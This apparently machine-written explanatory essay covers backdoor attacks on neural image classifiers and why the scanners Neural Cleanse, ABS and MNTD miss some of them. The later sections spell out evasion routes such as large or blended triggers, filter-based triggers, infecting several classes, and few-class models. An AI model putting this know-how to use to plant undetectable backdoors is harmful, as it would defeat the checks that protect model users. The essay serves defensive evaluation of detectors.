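# Why Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD miss backdoors that break their assumptions

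## Backdoors, model scanning and the three premises

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during or after training. The model does its job normally until an input carries a particular pattern, the trigger, and then it gives the answer that the attacker chose. The problem is mostly one of supply chains. Training a large neural network costs a lot, so people download finished models or pay someone else to do the training, and nobody can read off from millions of weights what a network has learnt to do. Model scanners are an attempt to close that gap: a scanner takes in a finished model and puts out a verdict, clean or backdoored. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD are three influential ones. Each rests on a premise, something that its designers took to be true of backdoored models and false of clean ones, and its verdicts are worth about as much as the premise.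 (Some papers write "trojaned" instead of "backdoored". The meaning is the same.)

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes one of the simplest backdoors. It starts with a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger is a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. Gu and colleagues added copies of some images to the training set with that pixel lit and a false label, so that a 1 with the pixel was labelled as a 5, for instance. They then trained the network on the combined set.

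The training algorithm treats the false labels like any others. It adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels, and the result is a network that goes by the shape of the digit unless the corner pixel is lit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. On clean images the error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and for some pairs it was slightly below. On images with the lit pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. (The 1-to-5 pair was the worst of the 90.)

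A buyer who checks this network on held-out test images will measure only its error on clean images, which looks fine. The buyer could search for a single-pixel trigger, since there are only 784 places to try. But there are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels out of 784, even ignoring brightness, and a trigger can also be a sticker, a pair of glasses or a colour filter. Gu and colleagues also backdoored a detector of US traffic signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the model without the backdoor.

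### Measures and types of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it classifies as the attacker wants. An attacker needs a high attack success rate and also high clean accuracy, because the buyer checks clean accuracy.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that carries the trigger and a false label, and it can be tiny. Gu and colleagues' digit attack worked with 10% of the training set poisoned. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues needed only 57 photographs with the same purple sunglasses pasted on, in a face-recognition training set of around 600,000. That is less than 0.01% of the set, yet the attack success rate exceeded 90%. Their attacker did not know the network's architecture or the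 rest of the training data.

Many detectors give each model a score, and the usual measure of how good the scores are is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. An AUC of 100% means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly, but because the AUC measures only ranking, it doesn't specify the cut-off, which a defender needs to judge a single model.

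Triggers come in several forms. A patch overwrites a fixed part of the image, as the lit pixel does. A blended trigger lies faintly over the whole of it. Chen and colleagues mixed a picture of Hello Kitty into photographs of faces by the formula x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the trigger picture and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the trigger. With a small α, people hardly notice it. (A patch fits the same formula, with α equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 outside.)

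Patches and blended triggers apply one fixed pattern to every image. A feature-space trigger is a transformation, so the pixel changes differ from image to image and there is no fixed pattern to find. *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019) used two Instagram filters as triggers. Nashville yellows a picture and raises its contrast, and Gotham turns it a bluish black and white. These backdoors reached an attack success rate of 99% with no loss of clean accuracy.

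It also matters which inputs the trigger works on and which classes it sends them to. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger sends inputs of every class to one target class. This is the standard case, and *Neural Cleanse* makes it part of its definition of a backdoor. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to a different class. Gu and colleagues trained a digit network in which the trigger turned every digit i into i + 1. The network mislabelled more than 99% of the images with the trigger, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

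A source-specific attack, such as the 1-to-5 backdoor, works only on inputs of chosen classes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, call this a partial backdoor and point out that it can evade any detector designed on the assumption that the trigger works on every class. In exchange, the attacker can't use the trigger on inputs from other classes.

### What a model scanner has to work with

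Scanning a finished model is only one way to look for a backdoor. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts detectors by the level at which they operate. Dataset-level methods search the training data for poisoned samples. Input-level methods screen the inputs users send to a deployed model. STRIP, for example, strongly perturbs each incoming image and checks whether the prediction changes. The prediction for a normal image usually changes, while an image with the trigger tends to stay in the attacker's chosen class. Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD work at the model level, using the model and some clean inputs but no training data.

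How much they receive beyond that varies:

- Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's weights, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests.
- For ABS, Liu and colleagues ask for the model and at least one image per class.
- MNTD needs no weights at all. Xu and colleagues only query the model and read its outputs, but they also need a small clean data set with which to train models of their own. In their experiments it was 2% of the size of the set behind the backdoored model.

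This is the realistic position for someone who has downloaded a model. The training data is usually unavailable, and it may be clean anyway, since an attacker can also alter a finished network's weights directly. Input-level screening has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use, whereas a scan runs once, before deployment. However, a scanner has no access to the trigger, and the space of possible triggers is far too large to search. It has to infer from the model alone that a trigger exists, which is possible only if backdoors leave some recognisable trace, so scanning methods rely on premises about that trace.

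### The premises, and what their authors conceded

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) assumes that a far smaller change will push inputs of every other class into the backdoor's target class than into any ordinary class. This comparison requires ordinary classes, and Wang and colleagues state that they assume most labels are uninfected. They argue that attackers want stealth and will not risk planting many backdoors in one model. That argument seems weak, because all ten classes of the all-to-all digit network are infected and the network shows no sign of it on clean data.

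Liu and colleagues introduced ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), also in 2019. It assumes that a backdoor works through one or a few neurons, so that raising the activation of a single compromised neuron is enough to make the model assign any input to the target class. Gu and colleagues had already found some evidence for this in the traffic-sign model, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, though these were groups rather than single neurons.

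Of the three teams, Liu and colleagues are the most open about how their method could fail. They call ABS "heuristics based" and say it critically assumes that the trigger works on inputs of any class with high probability, and that stimulating one neuron is enough, without stimulating several interacting neurons together. They add that either assumption may fail in new settings, making ABS ineffective. They also assume a single trigger per target class. They write that extending the method to groups of neurons would take little new code but would enormously enlarge the search.

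The premise of Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which first appeared in 2019 and reached a conference in 2021, is less plain. Xu and colleagues train many small models, some clean and some backdoored in randomly varied ways, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. They claim to make no assumption about the attack, which is right in the sense that MNTD has no explicit rule about trigger size or the number of neurons. But the classifier learns from examples, so it will recognise a new backdoored model only if that model resembles the backdoored training models in whatever features the classifier relies on. That resemblance is MNTD's premise, and it is harder to examine than the other two because nobody has stated what those features are. Xu and colleagues do report good results on attacks they left out of the training mix, so their claim has evidence behind it.

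### Three ways for a scanner to fail

When a scanner passes a backdoored model as clean, the reason matters. The attack may lie outside the detector's threat model, which is the set of attacks and resources its paper lists as covered. A user who has read the paper has little reason to complain about such a miss. The table gives a rough summary of each team's claims.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | ABS | MNTD |
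| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small patch, all-to-one | covered | covered | covered |
| Large or blended trigger | outside: assumes a small trigger | covered | covered |
| Feature-space trigger | outside: looks for a fixed pixel pattern | simple filters only | covered by the general claim |
| All-to-all | outside: assumes most classes are uninfected | outside | covered |
| Source-specific | covered with an extension | not a goal | not singled out |

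The same attack can fall outside one scanner's scope but within another's. If a backdoor triggered by a photo filter evades Neural Cleanse, it shows a known limit of that method, but if it evades ABS, it counts against ABS's claim to detect such backdoors.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and trains the model to evade it, for instance by making triggered and clean inputs produce similar activations inside the network. Security researchers expect defences to struggle against such attacks, and few conclude from one successful attack that a detector is useless against other attackers.

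In the third kind of failure, the detector misses a standard attack that falls within its threat model and comes from an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The attack succeeds because the task has fewer classes, the network is deeper, or the poisoning rate is lower than in the original experiments. This is arguably the worst of the three for a user, since it can happen even when the attack is within the stated scope and the attacker is unsophisticated.

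*SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, reports more than 3,000 experiments in which the defences' effectiveness varied substantially with the evaluation set-up. It also found bias in how researchers choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before a run. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues similarly tested detectors for text models by varying how the attacker plants the backdoor.

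### The test by Qiu and colleagues

The most direct study of ordinary failures in these three scanners is *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* by Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022). They asked whether each detector is robust within its own stated threat model and, if not, which factors break it. They rebuilt all three from the original teams' released code and describe two failure cases for each.

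Their attacks are deliberately ordinary. They used MNIST and two sets of 32-by-32 colour images: CIFAR-10, with ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and GTSRB, with 43 classes of German traffic signs. For Neural Cleanse and ABS, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the CIFAR-10 images and a white triangle in the bottom left corner of the traffic signs. Each trigger covers about 3.5% of the image, or about 36 of its 1,024 pixels. These attacks were all-to-one, with the first class as the target. They tested MNTD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with triggers and target classes drawn at random by MNTD's own code, so the 3.5% figure does not apply there.

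This design is sensible for showing that a failure exists, because the trigger is neither unusually large nor exotic, but it is poor for estimating how often scanners fail. The Neural Cleanse and ABS experiments use one trigger and one target class per data set, and all the experiments ran on a single machine with a consumer graphics card.

The journal version, *Toward a Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2023), keeps the question and the three scanners and adds a fourth detector, SCAn, which inspects data rather than models. Its abstract lists five factors behind the failures: binary classification, poisoning rate, model complexity, the need to judge a single model, and sensitivity to hyperparameters. The list omits one of the 2022 tests of ABS, in which Qiu and colleagues held the backdoored model's weights within a narrow band around those of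 a clean model, spreading the backdoor over many neurons. They count this as an ordinary failure, but it looks closer to an adaptive attack because the constraint directly undermines what ABS depends on.

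## How Neural Cleanse decides that a model is backdoored

Neural Cleanse uses a search to build its own trigger for each of the model's classes, then compares the triggers' sizes with a statistical test. If one trigger is much smaller than the others, the method flags the model as backdoored and the class that trigger leads to as the suspected target. Either the search or the test can fail while the other works.

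### Building a trigger for every class

Wang and colleagues describe a trigger with a pattern and a mask. The pattern, Δ, holds a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask, m, holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern covers the original. Together they turn an image x into a new image x′:

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

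Here i and j are the row and column of a pixel, and c is its colour channel (red, green or blue). This is the blending formula of Chen and colleagues with a separate weight for each pixel instead of the single α. Because the weights can be fractions, an algorithm can grow or shrink the mask in small steps.

Neural Cleanse measures a trigger's size by the L1 norm of its mask, which is the sum of the mask's values. The pattern's colours don't affect the size. A solid 4-by-4 square has a norm of 16. A pattern that covers a whole 32-by-32 image at 20% strength has a norm of about 205, although people may find it much harder to notice.

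To find a small trigger for a class t, Neural Cleanse solves an optimisation problem on a set of clean images:

minimise, over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

In this formula, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered image. The loss ℓ (cross-entropy) is low when the model gives class t a high probability, and |m| is the norm of the mask. The coefficient λ sets how much the mask's size matters relative to getting the model to predict t. The model's weights stay fixed. At each step, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each mask value and colour would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower it.

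Increasing λ tends to shrink the trigger until it no longer works. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust λ during the run so that the finished trigger makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean images as class t. They report that detection was not sensitive to the exact percentage.

Then the whole search starts again for the next class. A ten-class model yields ten triggers and ten norms.

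The search nearly always succeeds, even for classes that have no backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse found a trigger with a high success rate for any class on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It links this to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that make an untampered network misclassify most images. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports the same behaviour in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 99% of images, whether or not the model was backdoored.

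Finding a working trigger is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, so Neural Cleanse judges by the trigger's size. The CLIP results give some reason to doubt that measure too. The mask for the class under scrutiny was about 7,500 units smaller than the comparison value even in the clean case, and 13,000 to 20,000 units smaller with a backdoor.

### The inequality

Wang and colleagues write δ(∀→t) for the smallest change that sends inputs of every class into class t, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. Their premise is that, if t is the target class of a backdoor,

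δ(∀→t) ≤ |T| ≪ min δ(∀→i), where the minimum runs over all the other classes i.

The "≤" and the "≪" are separate claims, and they have very different standing.

The "≤" sets an upper bound on the size of the trigger that the search should find, and it is true almost by definition. If the attacker's trigger sends every input to class t, it is one of the triggers that the search could return, so the smallest trigger that does this cannot be bigger. This holds for triggers of any size and for any network.

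In practice the bound is a little looser. Gradient-based optimisation can get stuck on a trigger that is better than all its near neighbours but not the smallest possible. In their own later experiments, Xiang, Xiong and Li repeated this search several times from random starting points and kept the smallest result. The attacker's trigger may also fall short of the 99% requirement. Three of the four triggers that Wang and colleagues planted themselves worked on only 97.0% to 97.4% of test images. In either case, the reconstructed trigger could be larger than the real one.

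The "≪" is an empirical claim that there is a wide gap between the target class and all the others. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this gap. It requires the attacker to pick a small trigger and the ordinary classes to be hard to reach with a single pattern. That difficulty depends on the task and the network, which neither the attacker nor the defender may have considered. Wang and colleagues suggest that the norms for ordinary classes reflect how distinct the classes are from one another, and that models with more classes tend to have larger norms.

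Neural Cleanse flags a label when the trigger it reconstructs for that label is much smaller than those for the other labels. Large triggers get past the detector by closing this gap, although the backdoor still works.

### From norms to an anomaly index

A fixed limit on the norm would not be much use, because norms grow with the size of the image. In the original experiments, the reconstructed trigger for the target class had a norm of 12 on small digit images and 171 on larger photographs of faces. Neural Cleanse instead compares each class with the other classes of the same model. It takes the median of all the norms and then the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the norms from that median. The anomaly index is

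(median norm − smallest norm) / (1.4826 × MAD)

and an index above 2 means "backdoored".

Neural Cleanse uses the median and the MAD instead of the mean and standard deviation because one tiny norm barely changes them. The same norm would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation, making itself look less unusual than it is. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, since the MAD of a normal distribution is about 0.67 standard deviations. The index is therefore roughly the number of standard deviations by which the smallest norm lies below the median.

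Suppose the search produces these norms for a ten-class model: 12, 78, 85, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118 and 126. The median is 97.5. The sorted distances from it are 2.5, 2.5, 6.5, 7.5, 12.5, 12.5, 19.5, 20.5, 28.5 and 85.5, and their median is 12.5. The denominator is 1.4826 × 12.5, or about 18.5. The smallest norm is 85.5 below the median, so its index is 85.5 / 18.5, or about 4.6, and Neural Cleanse flags the model.

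If the attacker uses a bigger trigger, so that the norm for the target class is 70 instead of 12, the median and the MAD stay the same. The index drops to 27.5 / 18.5, about 1.5, and Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean. The backdoor may still work on every image, and its class still has the smallest norm of the ten. For this model, Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor once the norm rises above about 60.

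The verdict also depends on how much the norms of the ordinary classes vary. In a model with norms 12, 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 140, 160, 180 and 200, the suspicious norm is again 12, less than a third of the next smallest, so the inequality holds reasonably well. But the ordinary norms are now much more spread out. The median is 110, the MAD is 50, and the index is only 98 / 74.1, about 1.3. Even a norm of zero would give only 1.5, so no backdoor with a single target class could push this model over the threshold, however small its trigger. A model can satisfy the inequality and still pass the test because the inequality compares the target class's norm with the smallest of the others, whereas the index measures its distance from the median in units of the spread.

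### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They made four of them using Gu and colleagues' poisoning method, adding a white square that covered about 1% of the image to the bottom right corner of 10% to 20% of the training images. These four models classified MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, and faces from the YouTube Face and PubFig datasets. The networks ranged from four layers for the digits to 16 for PubFig.

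The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from another team. That team planted its backdoors without the training data, by designing triggers that strongly activated chosen neurons. The triggers covered about 7% of the image.

| Model | Classes | Attack success rate | Norm of the attacker's trigger | Norm of the reconstructed trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 10 | 99.9% | 16 | 12.0 |
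| GTSRB | 43 | 97.4% | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig | 65 | 97.0% | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 3,598 | 574.2 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions all stayed below 2. Every reconstructed trigger was smaller than the attacker's, and the norm for the target class was always well below the smallest norm for any other class. The results were the same when Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the test images instead of the training images, and when they replaced the white square in the four poisoned models with a square of randomly coloured pixels.

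In the four poisoned models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere, looked different, and was about a sixth or an eleventh of the real trigger's size. Planting those backdoors had apparently made the networks respond to a wider range of patterns, and the search found a compact one. This helps the detector, because the reconstructed trigger can be small enough to stand out even when the real one is fairly large. An attacker can therefore hardly count on a large trigger to avoid detection.

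Scanning so many classes was slow. The YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per class and 5.2 hours in all on one graphics card, and a full scan of a Trojan model could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the search gets close to its answer in the first few steps, so they stopped it early for every class, finished it only for the 100 classes with the smallest triggers, and used another 100 random classes to estimate the spread. This cut the time for YouTube Face to 1.3 hours, and the index hardly changed (3.92 instead of 3.91).

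These are good results, but they come from few models. Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark were the same network before the attack, so there were only five different clean models. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still get all five right about one time in six. The experiments are better evidence that small patches leave an unusually small trigger than that the false alarm rate is low.

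### Two classes, and three

The smallest task in the original experiments had ten classes. Qiu and colleagues proved that with two classes the anomaly index is a constant.

Call the two norms t₁ and t₂, with t₁ the smaller. Their median is the midpoint, (t₁ + t₂)/2. Both norms lie at the same distance from the midpoint, namely (t₂ − t₁)/2, so the MAD is also (t₂ − t₁)/2. The numerator of the index is the distance from the smaller norm to the midpoint, which is (t₂ − t₁)/2 yet again. It cancels, and what remains is

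1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67

whatever the two norms are. The only exception is two exactly equal norms, for which the index is zero divided by zero. With norms of 1 and 1,000 the index is 0.67, and with norms of 99 and 100 it is also 0.67. Since 0.67 is below 2, Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as clean.

With two classes, the test discards the information it needs, even if the search reconstructs the attacker's trigger perfectly and the inequality holds by a factor of a thousand. Two-class models have ordinary uses, such as sentiment classification and disease diagnosis, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) give as examples in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*. They explain that an outlier test has to estimate what an ordinary class looks like, and two classes provide too few numbers for that. They add that accuracy also suffers when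 the number of classes is above two but still small.

Three classes show how. Let the norms be a < b < c. The median is b, and the distances from it are b − a, 0 and c − b. The median of those three distances is the smaller of the two gaps. So the index is

(b − a) / (1.4826 × the smaller of b − a and c − b)

If the lower gap is the smaller one, it cancels and the index is 0.67 again. Otherwise the index is 0.67 times the ratio of the lower gap to the upper gap, so it exceeds 2 only when the lower gap is more than about 2.97 times the upper one.

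This can produce strange results. A model with norms 10, 100 and 140 has an index of 1.5 and passes, although its smallest trigger is only a tenth as large as the next. A model with norms 80, 100 and 105 has an index of 2.7, and Neural Cleanse flags it because the other two norms are close together. If c is more than about 34% larger than b, the index stays below 2 even when a is zero.

The test can also raise false alarms on three-class models. If the norms in a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, the lower gap would be large enough to trigger the test about 23% of the time. (The ratio of the gaps depends only on a direction in a plane, and all directions are equally likely, so the figure follows from trigonometry.) If the test used the true median and spread instead of estimating them from three numbers, the rate would be about 7%. *Investigation of finite-sample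 properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) reports more generally that the MAD is seriously biased in small samples, even for perfectly normal data.

### Many classes

More classes give a better estimate of the spread, but they also make a false alarm more likely. Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by stating that a value beyond it has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It applies to a single value, but a model with K classes has K norms, and any one of them can raise an alarm.

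An idealised estimate of this effect assumes that a clean model's norms are independent and normally distributed, and that the test uses their true median and spread. The test flags only unusually small norms, and each norm has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance that at least one of K norms does so is 1 − 0.977^K, which is about 21% for a ten-class model, 63% for a 43-class traffic-sign model, and practically 100% for the 1,283 classes of YouTube Face. Real norms may not fit these assumptions, so the percentages are only illustrative.

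Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, raise the same objection to the threshold. They point out that it implicitly assumes a single norm, and that it treats unusually large triggers as suspicious too, although only small ones indicate a backdoor. For their own detector they use a threshold that rises with the number N of ordinary values:

threshold = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here β is the false alarm rate that the defender will accept, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With β at 5%, the threshold is about 2.57 for ten values, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. This would cost Neural Cleanse some detections. The backdoored YouTube Face model, with its index of 3.92, would just slip through. (The comparison is rough, since Xiang and colleagues apply their test to the reciprocals of the trigger sizes.)

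So does Neural Cleanse raise more false alarms on models with more classes? Three teams have run it on clean models for which the number of classes is ten or 43:

| Team and data set | Classes | Clean models flagged | Idealised rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 21% |
| Xiang and colleagues, Imagenette | 10 | 1 of 10 | 21% |
| Qiu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0 of 4 | 21% |
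| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 10 | 0 of 1 | 21% |
| Xiang and colleagues, GTSRB | 43 | 1 of 10 | 63% |
| Qiu and colleagues, GTSRB | 43 | 2 of 4 | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues, GTSRB | 43 | 0 of 1 | 63% |

(Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes.) In total, there were false alarms on 5 of 25 ten-class models and 3 of 15 models with 43 classes, which is 20% in both cases. These totals are crude because the teams used different networks and settings. They show no sign of the rise with the number of classes that the idealised calculation predicts, but they do suggest that the false alarm rate is well above the 5% that the threshold seems to imply.

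On CIFAR-10, an alarm from Neural Cleanse was weak evidence of a backdoor. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, it flagged 40% of the clean models and only 55% of the models with an all-to-one backdoor. Half of those backdoors used a faint pattern along the image's diagonals rather than a small patch, which partly explains the misses but not the false alarms.

The idealisation probably fails because real norms are not normally distributed. They can't be negative, so they can fall only so far below the median, and Wang and colleagues note that the distribution is lopsided. If the 1,283 norms in their clean YouTube Face model were normally distributed, the smallest would typically lie more than three standard deviations below the median, but the model's anomaly index was under 2.

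In the backdoored YouTube Face model, Neural Cleanse marked 23 ordinary classes as infected besides the real target, not far from the 29 that a normal distribution would produce. In Trojan Square it marked one ordinary class, where a normal distribution would produce about 60. Wang and colleagues do not explain why 23 ordinary classes crossed the threshold in the backdoored YouTube Face model and none did in the clean version. They argue that such errors do little harm, because the marked classes are more vulnerable than the rest and repairing them reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable when the model has a backdoor anyway, but marking even one class in a clean model makes the whole verdict wrong.

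Some false alarms may come more from the clean models themselves than from the threshold. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, hypothesizes that detectors raise more false alarms on models with natural vulnerabilities, weaknesses that arise in ordinary training and resemble a backdoor. Xiang and colleagues call them intrinsic backdoors and find them especially troublesome between pairs of classes. A very small change may make a model classify a picture of one animal as another, even when no small pattern makes it classify every image as that animal.

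To detect source-specific attacks, an extended version of Neural Cleanse builds one trigger for every pair of a source class and a target class, instead of one per target class, and looks for outliers among them. A ten-class model requires 90 triggers. Wang and colleagues report success with this version on one backdoored pair of digits in MNIST. Xiang and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10, building the triggers differently and setting a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. When they applied their outlier test directly to all the pairs, it flagged all ten of their clean models.

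## Where the small-trigger premise fails

An attacker can break Neural Cleanse's premise by using a large trigger, one with no fixed pattern, one that works only on some inputs, or several target classes. The premise can also fail without any effort by the attacker, because ordinary training may leave a clean class with a small trigger of its own, or the search may settle on the wrong pattern.

### Large triggers

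Liu and colleagues trained VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 and planted triggers that covered between 2% and 25% of the image. Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered 4% of the image or less, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. On CIFAR-10's 32-by-32 images, 4% is about 41 pixels and 6% is about 61, so enlarging the trigger by about 20 pixels was enough to hide most of the backdoors.

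The same paper also gives a detection rate of about 67% for 6% triggers on CIFAR-10, from a test on four architectures in which Neural Cleanse used all 50,000 training images. The rates ranged from 60% for VGG19 to 73% for two residual networks (ResNets). With only one image per class, the overall rate fell to 20%. The search can then find a small pattern that moves just those ten images into an ordinary class, so the target class no longer stands out. VGG19 scored 60% in this test but 40% in the other, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference. The number of images may explain it, but Liu and colleagues don't specify how many they used for the 40% figure.

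Wang and colleagues got much better results in their own tests of larger triggers. On traffic signs, they enlarged a white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16. The target class's norm remained distinguishable from the others until the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. In this table, the CIFAR-10 result comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Wang and colleagues.

| Data set | Classes | Network | Largest trigger detected |
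| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19 layers | 4% of the image (6% in some cases) |
| MNIST | 10 | 4 layers | 18% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 layers | 19% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 8 layers | 39% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the limit to the norms of the ordinary classes, which tend to grow with the number of classes. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten and their limits differ widely. The images probably matter too, and perhaps the network. One small pattern will rarely make a network classify every handwritten digit as a 5, but on CIFAR-10 something that looks like a wing or an antler can be enough to change the predicted class.

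The size at which a trigger becomes undetectable varies by model. This limit applies to the reconstructed trigger, which may be several times smaller than the attacker's.

Attackers may avoid large triggers because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people can spot them more easily. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, and by then stealth may matter less. This argument is strongest for systems that process images without a person looking at them.

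Blended triggers are also large, because they faintly cover the whole image. Xu and colleagues laid random pixels over entire images at 5% to 20% strength. On MNIST, such a trigger has a norm between 39 and 157, compared with at most 25 for the patches in the same experiments. Yet Neural Cleanse detected blended triggers almost as well as patches, with an AUC of 90% compared with 92%. One possible reason is that the networks also responded to a more compact pattern, as the two Trojan models did.

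On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 57% for blended triggers and 54% for patches. The patches covered at most 2.4% of the image, and Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor at that size. But the networks of Xu and colleagues classified only about 61% of clean images correctly, compared with about 93% for the clean VGG19 networks of Liu and colleagues. Almost any small alteration may change a poorly trained network's prediction, which would shrink the norms of the ordinary classes as well. These CIFAR-10 results are therefore weak evidence about trigger size.

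### Triggers without a fixed pattern

A patch of any size is one of the patterns the search could return, so it sets an upper bound on the norm for the target class. A feature-space trigger sets no such bound, because the search can't return it.

Mixing a fixed colour into a pixel, as Neural Cleanse does, can only reduce the difference between two images at that pixel. The Nashville filter raises the contrast, which generally increases the difference. The Gotham filter turns the picture black and white by combining its three colour channels, but Neural Cleanse changes each channel separately. No choice of mask and pattern can therefore reproduce either filter, so even if the backdoor works perfectly, there is no reason to expect Neural Cleanse to reconstruct a small trigger.

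For each architecture, Liu and colleagues trained six models with feature-space backdoors, using the two filters at three poisoning rates. They ran Neural Cleanse five times on each model and counted a success only if it flagged the true target class. Even with the full training set, the detection rate was between 17% and 33%. The few successes suggest that a small patch can sometimes affect the network much as the filter does, perhaps through its colour.

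Input-dependent triggers cause the same problem. The attacker generates a different pattern for each image, and the pattern for one image need not work on another, but Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that work on all images. Some later detectors search for a transformation instead of a patch.

### Several target classes

An attacker can also plant several backdoors in one model, each with its own small trigger and target class. The search still finds a small trigger for every infected class, but the outlier test fails because small norms are no longer unusual.

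The ten-class example from the previous section had one infected class with a norm of 12 and nine ordinary classes with norms between 78 and 126. Its anomaly index was 4.6. Suppose the attacker infects more classes and their norms also drop to between 10 and 18:

| Infected classes | Norms | Median | Anomaly index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10, 12, 14, 90, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126 | 97.5 | 3.6 |
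| 4 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 95, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126 | 97.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 100, 104, 110, 118, 126 | 59 | 0.7 |

With three or four infected classes, the median stays the same, but the MAD grows because more norms lie far from the median. With five, the median falls between the infected and clean groups, and Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean. If the attacker infects eight classes, the two remaining clean ones become the outliers, but Neural Cleanse ignores their unusually large norms because it flags only unusually small ones.

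In experiments by Wang and colleagues, detection failed somewhat earlier than in this example. Neural Cleanse worked with up to 3 of 10 classes infected on MNIST, 8 of 43 on GTSRB, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face, or between 19% and 37% of the classes.

These experiments also count against the assumption that attackers will infect only a minority of classes. The networks for MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig could hold a separate trigger for every class with no loss of clean accuracy. The average attack success rate dropped noticeably only on YouTube Face, once more than 15.6% of the classes had a trigger. An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse therefore has a reason to plant more backdoors, since beyond a certain number they keep one another from being detected.

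A careful defender still has some options. In the traffic-sign models, every trigger reconstructed for an infected class had a smaller norm than any reconstructed for a clean class, and it looked like the real trigger, so a person inspecting the results could become suspicious. The defender could also repair the model without waiting for a detection result, by training it to classify images correctly even when they contain the reconstructed triggers. When Wang and colleagues did this for a traffic-sign model with all 43 classes infected, the average attack success rate fell to 2.83%.

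Several triggers for the same target class are much less of a problem for detection. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all leading to one class. A single run found only one of them, but one small trigger is enough to flag the model. Repairing the model took three rounds of detection and retraining to bring the attack success rate of all nine triggers below 5%.

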